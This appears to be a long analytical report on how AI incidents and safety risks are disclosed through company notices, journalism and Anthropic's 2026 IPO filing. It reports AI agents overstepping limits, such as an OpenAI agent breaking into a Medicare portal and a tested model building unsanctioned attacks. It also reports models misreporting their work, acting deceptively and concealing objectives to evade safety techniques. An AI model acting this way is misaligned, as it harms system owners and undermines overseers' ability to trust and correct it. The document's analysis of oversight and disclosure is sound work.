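After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for similar behaviour and found an intrusion that the victim had missed. On 18 June, an agent researching public medical spending had broken into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The agent retrieved aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patient records.

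Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* follows the case through almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. It notified the agency responsible for the portal on 10 September, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff read the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

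Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and criticised OpenAI for taking "way too long". He also ordered an investigation, which would examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The official account changed too. In September the deputy prime minister said the agent's contact with three other public bodies appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The November timeline includes a failed attempt to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

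### How long disclosure took

The disclosure lag is the time between an incident, or its discovery, and its disclosure to those affected or to the public. Other developers also had incidents in 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Developer's notice to the victim | Public disclosure |
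|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Google's case | May | Unknown | Unknown | About 19 September, when Google confirmed a press report |
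| Meta's case | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A missing discovery date doesn't show that a company was slow, but it leaves unclear whether the company failed to notice the incident or noticed it and kept quiet. Better monitoring would fix the first problem, and a duty to report would fix the second. Either problem could explain why Anthropic disclosed its breaches at least three months after the earliest one and why Google took more than three and a half months to confirm its case.

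OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the Medicare intrusion and at least another 29 to report it, or 84 days in all. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

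OpenAI did that for Hugging Face, notifying the company on the day OpenAI made the connection and publishing preliminary findings the next day. The Hugging Face attack was far more serious, which may explain the difference. But Hugging Face had also already made the attack public and had evidence that pointed to OpenAI. In the Medicare case, nobody outside OpenAI knew anything had happened, so OpenAI could choose when to report it.

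Victims can also have reasons to delay disclosure. In September an official at the Australian agency planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. By then the agency had taken the portal offline and was still checking its logs. A short delay can protect a system while its owner repairs it, but only if the owner knows about the flaw.

Voluntary disclosure still deserves some credit. The Australian government might never have learned of the Medicare intrusion if OpenAI had not looked for it. By 18 September, according to press coverage quoted in the Australian emails, OpenAI had set itself deadlines of six business days to publish incidents "ready for disclosure" and 12 for those that needed a minor investigation. But OpenAI decides which incidents are ready, so it keeps much of the control over timing that proposed legal deadlines would remove.

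## What journalism adds, selects and distorts

Journalists can publish a fact about a model or an incident before the company that holds the records chooses to disclose it. Google, for example, confirmed its May incident only after a press report. Journalists also choose which safety claims get wide attention, and they explain technical findings to readers who don't read system cards.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

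On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The report filled a gap in the developer's own documents, because a model that fails its safety tests and stays inside the company may never get a system card.

The Journal's named source was Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters summary of the story, reports her account that GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deception than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. She said it also had trouble with "scope authorization", pressing on without the user's permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had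 become better at finishing difficult tasks. Jain told the Journal that it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Its public explanation matched the Journal's report but sounded milder. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) recalled in November that OpenAI had said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at "how it communicates back to the user". The Journal's summary called the second problem deception. OpenAI wasn't hiding this description, since Ray reports that Jain expressed the same idea to other media. But the two accounts don't independently confirm each other, because OpenAI supplied both.

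Neither account included test scores. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the Journal's report didn't identify those evaluations. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what threshold OpenAI had set or how far the model had fallen short of it.

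The missing scores became more important on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the system card, where OpenAI admits that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. They performed similarly to it on most other alignment tests. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because it reported its work badly, then released a model that had also got worse at a form of honest reporting. The second decline may have been much smaller, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare the two. Bloomberg's story on the release repeated the reason for shelving GPT-6.1 and didn't mention the new result.

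### What a resignation can prove

Employees can also become sources without their company's approval. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune (2026), two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of his claims. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science.

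Axios' *Scoop* (2026), based on an interview with Coxon the next day, added facts that help readers judge his post. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, left two months before any of his shares would have vested, and still held shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners".

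Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon is sincere, because he no longer gains if Anthropic's value rises. His stake in OpenAI is a possible conflict of interest, though he criticised OpenAI just as harshly. But he could be sincere and still be wrong about the future, and his resignation can't show that a particular model has crossed a danger threshold. His own testimony favours Anthropic on whether it was already sacrificing safety.

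His account of what he saw at work is more useful. Other researchers can check his statement to Axios that models recognising tests had become "just a daily fact". He also wrote that executives express fears in private that they tone down for the press. This is second-hand evidence of their beliefs, but Hubinger supported part of it by stating his own.

Resignations also can't show how common a view is, because an alarmed employee who leaves may become news but a calm colleague who stays rarely does. The best employee source for a claim about misconduct would provide a document, a date or a test result that someone else could check. That source would take a greater legal risk than Coxon did by publishing his opinions, so whistleblower protection would matter more.

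### Which warnings get attention

Coxon's post got more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why it spread so much further than similar warnings. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, had resigned in February with a letter saying "the world is in peril". His job was closer to safety than Coxon's, so expertise alone doesn't explain the difference.

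The timing probably helped, since Coxon resigned after a summer of security incidents and shortly before Anthropic was due to publish its stock-market prospectus. A senior colleague also agreed with him in public. Of these circumstances, only the colleague's agreement bears on whether the warning was correct, and it is one more opinion. The number of views shows how much the public cared, not how strong the evidence was.

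Reporters also choose how to frame events. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented OpenAI's August pause as a move in a contest with Anthropic, which had just insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. The rivalry was real, since both companies were preparing to sell shares. But "blinks" suggests a loss of nerve, and a reader could miss that OpenAI was responding to test results and a serious incident.

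A story can also look better supported than it is because many outlets repeat it. CNA, Digital Trends and The Free Press Journal all drew on the Journal's report about GPT-6.1 Astra, and the main evidence in all three was the account of one OpenAI executive, Jain. Reuters asked OpenAI for comment and got no immediate reply, and no reporter could rerun the tests because the model was unreleased. This case shows why journalists sometimes can't check a company's claims, though one story can't show how often they do.

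### How qualifications disappear

In its August announcement about Astra, OpenAI said only that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability, and it paused only part of its internal work on the model. Other publications kept these two qualifications to varying degrees.

| Publication | The danger | The pause |
|---|---|---|
| Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) | OpenAI slowed the model over cyber concerns | "Some portions" of the work, with a release still to come |
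| MacRumors' *OpenAI Delays Next Major AI Model 'Astra' Over Critical Hacking Concerns* (2026) | "Critical" in the headline, "cannot rule out" in the text | The model is delayed |
| OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) | Assessments "revealed" what the model may be able to do | OpenAI "has paused development" |

The last row comes from a monitor of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as an official view. But a researcher or an official who searches the monitor in a few years may find this entry before OpenAI's original post, and read that all development stopped.

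In August, headline writers who dropped "cannot rule out" claimed more than anyone outside OpenAI knew. Their headlines proved nearly right when OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in early September.

Headlines about GPT-6.1 went further than the Journal's report, which described the model as more deceptive than its predecessor. That description would fit a rise from 1% of tasks to 2%, or from 10% to 50%. The headline of Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, left out the comparison. The Blaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026) featured the claim that the model "wouldn't stop acting like a supervillain".

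The Blaze supported its headline with a test of a different model. The UK AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, and found that it developed and tested an unsanctioned attack 38.8% of the time, over four times as often as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The Blaze's text explains that this was an earlier model in a simulated, offline environment. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the institute stressed that the tests didn't attack real systems. The Next Web reported that the institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The finding is still worrying, because nobody had asked the model to attack. But it doesn't show how the released product behaves with its safeguards on, and it isn't direct evidence about GPT-6.1.

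Press coverage changed Hubinger's reply to Coxon in a similar way. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), he also said the risk from current models was low, but most headlines omitted this. Axios' headline, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), is accurate but gives neither the probability nor the time frame. The computer scientist Cal Newport then presented this employee's forecast as a threat from the company in the title of his critical essay, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*.

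### How the press corrects itself

News organisations usually publish a correction when they get a name, date or number wrong. A headline that omits a condition is harder to challenge, because every word in it may be true. The editor can reply that the fourth paragraph states the condition, even though many readers will never get that far.

Other writers often supply the missing context instead. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* explained that Hubinger's number was a personal estimate, and that Coxon was worried about future systems that can improve themselves, not today's chatbots. This helps readers of the second article but leaves the first unchanged. Even a formal correction may not reach every copy. If the Journal had corrected its story on GPT-6.1, Reuters, the outlets that carried the Reuters version and the websites that summarised the Journal directly would each have had to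 notice and update their versions.

Companies can correct the press faster than anyone else because they have the records, but they have more reason to correct a headline that makes a model sound dangerous than one that makes it sound safe. If they published the underlying test result, other people could correct both kinds of headline.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think AI companies advertise their products by warning about them. They reason that a model too dangerous to release must be very powerful, and that customers may trust the company that seems most worried. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, notes that critics have questioned Anthropic's emphasis on catastrophe while it presents itself as the logical solution. A *Saturday Night Live* sketch made the same point when an actor playing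 Dario Amodei said, "I urge you to urge me to stop." A protester later put the line on a sign outside Anthropic's headquarters.

The criticism has some support. State of AI describes warnings as a way for Anthropic to distinguish its products from competitors', and notes that Coxon himself joined the company because of its reputation for safety. Warnings can therefore attract skilled staff as well as customers.

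Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt". State of AI agrees, because banks preparing a share sale don't want a senior employee announcing that the company has no plan for its most serious risk. Such a statement could also help a hostile senator or a lawyer suing the company. This is a good argument against the theory that Anthropic staged the resignation, but it doesn't rule out commercial motives for the company's many earlier warnings.

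General warnings also put a company's sales at less risk than admissions about a particular product. A warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic applies equally to every competitor, while an admission that a new model misreports its own work gives customers a reason to buy something else. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a planned October launch and had no new version of Astra to sell until mid-November. It also paused training of its most capable systems, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. Such delays are an expensive form of publicity, though a company might accept them if it expected an accident to cost it more.

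Several kinds of evidence could help separate sincere warnings from marketing:

- Private statements. If executives were exaggerating for publicity, they should sound calmer in private. Coxon claims the opposite, and internal messages could confirm or refute him.
- Customer behaviour. Sales data could show whether orders rise after a general warning and fall after the company admits a specific fault.
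- Timing. A company that publishes bad news before any journalist or victim has found it gives better evidence of candour than one that confirms a story already in print.

Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so its warnings clearly hadn't scared off investors, but nobody knows what the company would have been worth without them. Motives can also be mixed, since a researcher may sincerely fear a disaster while the sales team benefits from the publicity. The fear may be justified either way, so readers who want to know whether a model is dangerous have to look at the tests.

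### What limits reporters

Companies control most of the access reporters need. They often brief journalists before a launch under an embargo, an agreement not to publish until a set time. An embargo can give a reporter time to read a long system card before the launch, but often not enough to find an outside expert who can challenge it. A reporter who writes a hostile story may also worry about being left out of the next briefing.

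Unnamed sources can give reporters information that a company hasn't released, but readers can't assess their motives. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), an unnamed White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release. That may well be true, but it is also what an official would want the public to hear if the government preferred voluntary cooperation to regulation. Without a name, readers also can't tell how much the official knew.

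Publishers also have financial ties to the companies they cover. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, agreed in 2024 to license its journalism to OpenAI, while the parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI over copyright. The licensing deal could encourage gentle coverage and the lawsuit harsh coverage. But such a deal doesn't necessarily prevent awkward reporting, since the Journal broke the story about GPT-6.1 Astra. Smaller sites can have less obvious interests. State of AI, which defended Coxon against the charge of marketing, carries advertising for Outlever, which sells editorial systems to other businesses and is named as the site's backer.

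## What securities law makes companies tell investors about safety

US law requires a company to disclose its material risks when it first sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO), and investors can sue if the disclosure misleads them. Executives have more freedom when they talk to reporters, because the law seldom punishes them for leaving out a risk. Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 brought a frontier developer's statements about its own dangers under the IPO disclosure rules.

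### What a company must disclose

A company planning an IPO files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. The main part is the prospectus, which investors receive. SEC staff review drafts and ask for changes, but the agency doesn't vouch for the contents.

A company can keep the early drafts confidential as long as it publishes the filing at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. Anthropic announced its first draft in June without including any of the text. It published the filing on 26 October and its shares began trading on 19 November, so outsiders had 24 days to read it.

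SEC rules require a prospectus to disclose the investment's material risks as risk factors. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, the Court added in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and its size.

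Suppose a company worth $2 trillion faces a 1% chance of an accident that would halve its value. The expected loss to shareholders is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, which most investors would want to know about. If the same accident would also do $5 trillion of damage to other people, their expected loss is $50 billion. But that damage matters to the legal test only if it would hurt the company financially, for example through lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers.

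Congress wrote securities law to protect investors. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so they lose the same amount of money whether an accident only bankrupts the company or also kills everyone. A company can therefore comply fully with the law while disclosing little in its prospectus about how much a model might harm people who own no shares.

### When investors can sue

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is the strictest of the liability rules. It lets buyers sue a company if its registration statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. They can also sue the directors, the people who signed the statement and the banks that underwrote the offering, but these defendants can escape liability by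 showing that they investigated reasonably. The banks therefore have a reason to question a company's safety claims, though they check whether the wording is defensible rather than whether a model is safe.

Section 11 limits the damages investors can claim. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. If the price had fallen to $60 by the time an investor sued, they could claim up to $23 a share, less any part of the fall that the company could show had another cause. Someone who paid $111.50 on the first day could also claim no more than $23, because the calculation can't start above the offering price. While the shares are worth more than $83, a Section 11 claim normally yields nothing, even if the prospectus was false.

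Section 12(a)(2) of the same act lets buyers recover their money from a seller who used a misleading prospectus, unless the seller took reasonable care. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 covers fraud in connection with any purchase or sale of securities, and it can apply to statements outside the prospectus. An investor misled by a system card would normally have to sue under this rule and prove intent or recklessness. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone isn't enough for a claim under Rule 10b-5(b).

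A company's exposure also depends on how it phrases a claim. The examples in this table are illustrative, except the last, which is Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2.

| Statement | Legal category | What protects the company |
|---|---|---|
| "We care deeply about safety" | Puffery, praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on | Courts usually dismiss the claim |
| "Our safeguards will keep pace with our models" | Forward-looking statement, a claim about the future | Specific warnings printed alongside it |
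| "We believe the risk is low" | Opinion | Sincerity, unless the company left out facts that undercut the opinion |
| "The model used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios" | Fact | Nothing under Section 11, if the figure is false and material |

In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that shields many forward-looking statements from private lawsuits, but not statements made in connection with an IPO. Courts may still find that clear warnings made an optimistic IPO forecast harmless. Anthropic can use the safe harbour for forecasts it makes after the IPO, so its registration statement is probably the most legally exposed document it has published.

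The rule on opinions from *Omnicare* (2015) matters most for safety claims, because a verdict such as "low risk" is an opinion. A company doesn't break the law merely by being wrong, but it might if its own staff had told it that the tests behind the verdict were broken and it published the verdict without saying so.

A warning can also mislead investors if it describes a risk as hypothetical when the event has already happened. In 2021, the federal appeals court that covers California let investors proceed with a case against Alphabet, Google's parent, which had warned of possible privacy failures without disclosing one it had already found. An AI company that warns that its models "could" escape their test environments should therefore disclose any escapes that have already happened.

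### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Many concern ordinary problems such as competition and keeping staff. The most unusual is the warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic acknowledges that this concern exists even "within our organization", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

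Anthropic is more specific about misaligned behaviour. It told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. Nolan also quotes a warning that, because Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research, a misaligned model could undermine that work or plant flaws in the training of its successors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that Anthropic thinks such flaws could be "difficult to detect or remediate".

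Some of the warnings refer to past events. Anthropic cited its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous models can do, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also described a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code tool in September 2025 to try to break into roughly 30 targets. Naming these events makes it harder for an investor to argue later that Anthropic presented a known problem as a remote possibility.

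Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate, or that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. Its classifiers and monitoring might go out of date, and someone might circumvent them or accidentally switch them off.

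These statements sound very different from those Anthropic makes elsewhere. Some of the wording below comes from a September draft quoted in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026).

| Subject | To investors | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Models could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | The Mythos 5.1 system card puts the risk of catastrophic harm at "low" |
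| Dangerous capabilities | Anthropic may fail to identify what it should restrict | The Opus 5.5 card credits the model with CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities |
| Models that recognise tests | "A significant limitation" on assessing safety (draft) | Anthropic concedes that this makes Mythos 5.2 harder to predict |
| Pace | A "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier (draft) | Dario Amodei's September essay argues that developers must slow down |

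A system card reports a verdict on one model, and a risk factor warns that such verdicts could be wrong, so the two documents don't strictly contradict each other. But they emphasise different things, because the system card is meant to justify a release and the prospectus has to protect the company if the release goes badly. Someone who reads only the card will probably overestimate Anthropic's confidence. The prospectus does little to keep readers from underestimating it, because "could" covers both a remote possibility and a likely event. Amodei has been more precise in public, putting the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

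The tension over pace is more serious. In his essay, Amodei called for slower progress industry-wide, ideally by a year or two. In a close reading of the filing, thezvi concludes that Anthropic doesn't plan to slow down on its own, and that its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. A company can want everyone to slow down and refuse to do so alone without contradicting itself, but the refusal is clearer in the filing than in the essay.

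Wang and Soni also found that the draft didn't disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research, although Anthropic called the work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and staff. Earlier in September, the company had said that safety accounted for about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research in a sample week in July. One week is a small sample, but even that figure would help an investor judge the company's priorities better than more warnings would.

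### SpaceX and OpenAI

The length of a company's risk warnings is a poor measure of the danger, because companies and their lawyers have a lot of freedom in how much they write. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Risk factors took up about 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of its prospectus (14%), and those pages also had to cover its rockets. Anthropic's September draft used about 80 of 261 pages (31%) for risk factors. Yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI an F and Anthropic a C+.

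OpenAI filed a confidential draft in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Sam Altman later said the company had delayed its IPO to address safety concerns. The delay may have been responsible, but it also means OpenAI hasn't had to describe the Hugging Face attack to the public under Section 11. The fraud rules still apply because OpenAI sells shares privately, but private investors may receive information that the public never sees.

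### Who can hold Anthropic to its promises

Securities law punishes a company for misleading investors about a promise, but it doesn't require the company to keep it. Anthropic could weaken its Responsible Scaling Policy next year, disclose the change accurately and owe its shareholders nothing under these rules. Anyone who wanted to stop the change would have to go through the company's own governance.

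Anthropic has divided its voting power between several groups. The main ones, as set out in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, are these:

- Public investors own Class A shares, which carry one vote each.
- The seven co-founders jointly control a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. They lose it some time after fewer than three of them remain.
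- The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.
- Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, with votes on a few special matters.

Public investors can therefore never outvote the founders on ordinary business. Each continuing founder gets one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. This arrangement protects the company from shareholders who might demand riskier releases, but also the founders from those who think the company is being reckless.

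The trust is the main check on the founders. It can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it can replace four of the seven directors, and a new board could dismiss him. The trust has been slow to use its power. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that one of its four board seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May, so on 7 October its appointees made up three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could generally break a tie. The trust agreement wasn't public then. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

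It is also unclear whether a decision about a dangerous model would ever reach Anthropic's board. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, said he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Under the company's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make these decisions. The board does have a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

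OpenAI has a clearer rule on paper. In a memorandum with California's attorney general, it gave a committee of its controlling nonprofit the authority to halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The nonprofit can also remove every director of the business. But many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

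Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal structure gives the directors legal protection if they delay a profitable model, and Anthropic warned investors that it might do so.

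Delaware law makes it very hard to force such a delay at Anthropic, which is incorporated there. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and in a listed company they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the opening price, $2 million bought about 18,000 shares. An investment fund could easily afford that, but it would have to sue for a decision that might reduce its own profits. People who might be harmed by a model can't sue under this rule. The law also gives broad protection to directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest. Anthropic's safety promises are therefore enforceable mainly by people chosen by the company, its founders or its trustees.

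### What the share price shows

Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. The shares opened 34% higher the next morning, at $111.50, valuing the company at around $2 trillion including potential new shares, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. The rise reflects strong demand for the shares and is little evidence of whether Claude is safe.

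Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that some institutions had asked for a lower valuation, citing choppy markets, overexposure to AI, opposition to data centres and doubts about when large technology companies would profit from AI. The danger of the models was not among the reasons listed.

Even a well-informed investor who feared extinction would have little reason to discount Anthropic relative to other assets. If a share will be worth $200 in a good future and a bond $100, and both will be worthless if everyone dies, a 10% chance of extinction reduces their expected values to $180 and $90, so the share is still worth twice as much as the bond. thezvi makes the same point about Anthropic's shares and bonds, which perform identically if AI kills everyone.

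Smaller accidents could affect the price, because investors would survive to lose money from them. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road told the Los Angeles Times that the immediate issue was what "model misbehavior" means for the company's ability to grow. A sharp fall in the price after an incident would show that investors expected the incident to cost Anthropic money. But the price can also rise because a model is more capable, which may make the model more dangerous.

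### Insurers and lenders

Insurers have a reason to judge safety because they lose money when something goes wrong. They can inspect a client, charge more for bad practices or refuse to cover it. But an insurer cares about losses only up to the limit of its policy. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers therefore have the least reason to check a developer's claims about the largest risks.

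Lenders mainly want to know whether a company can repay them. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, which reflects financial risk in general. Anthropic's spending commitments may affect safety more than its lenders do. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic must pay for much of this computing whether it uses it or not. At the rate of its latest quarter, it would earn about $68 billion in revenue in a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due.

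These costs make a long pause expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash and other liquid assets even before the IPO, enough to cover that year's commitments twice. If it declines to pause over the next year, it can't easily claim it lacked the money.

### Candour, boilerplate or the wrong audience

People who have read the filing disagree about its value. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told the Associated Press that he admires the transparency required in US markets, because companies have to set out their risks "in a very clear way". Anthropic would probably not have published a warning about its declining ability to measure alignment so prominently in an advertisement. Unlike a system card, the filing also exposes Anthropic's directors and banks to possible liability without proof of intent if it is false.

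Sceptics see these risk disclosures as protective boilerplate. Jay Ritter, an IPO scholar at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Each extra warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company didn't disclose a problem, so lawyers have little reason to cut any. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's filing, which also admits that the company "cannot assure you" it will achieve that purpose. thezvi thinks the filing downplays the danger "quite a lot" and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering.

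Both sides have a point, but about different parts of the document. The general warnings about catastrophe commit Anthropic to very little, since almost no future event could prove them false. Statements about the present or past are more useful as evidence because someone could use records to disprove them, for example by showing that Anthropic's models had not become better at evading safety techniques or that the company had concealed a serious incident.

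Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that even a perfect prospectus would address the wrong people. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, keeps a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed by each. Those harmed include a doctor whose skills declined because of overreliance on an algorithm and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material. Anthropic's filing mentions overreliance once and never mentions the loss of skills. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", that would cover such harms and explain who checks an AI system and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

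Delaware law already requires something similar of public benefit corporations. At least every two years, such a company must report to its shareholders on how it has served its purpose and the people it affects. But the company sets its own measures of success, and unless its charter requires more, it doesn't have to get an outside check or publish the report. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results. His statement would have the same weakness unless lawmakers also decided who could sue over a false one, because the Kenyan worker has no equivalent of the right to sue that Section 11 gives shareholders.

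### What the SEC has punished

The SEC can bring its own cases, and in 2024 and 2025 it brought several over "AI washing", or false claims about using AI. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 between them in 2024 for exaggerating their use of AI. In 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors about a voice system that took restaurant orders. Most orders still needed human help. The SEC also accused the founder of the shopping app Nate of raising over $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contractors were making by hand.

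None of these cases concerned safety. The companies had exaggerated what their AI could do, while a frontier developer accused of a false safety claim would probably have understated what its model could do. Exaggeration is also easier to prove. An investigator can count how many orders needed a human, but would need expert help and unpublished tests to show that a company didn't believe its own rating of "low" risk.

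The SEC can punish a company for false reassurance about safety, as its case against Boeing shows. It charged Boeing with misleading investors about the 737 MAX after two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. After the first crash, in October 2018, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was safe. The SEC found that an internal review had already identified a flight-control system as a safety issue and that Boeing had left this out. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million without admitting or denying the findings.

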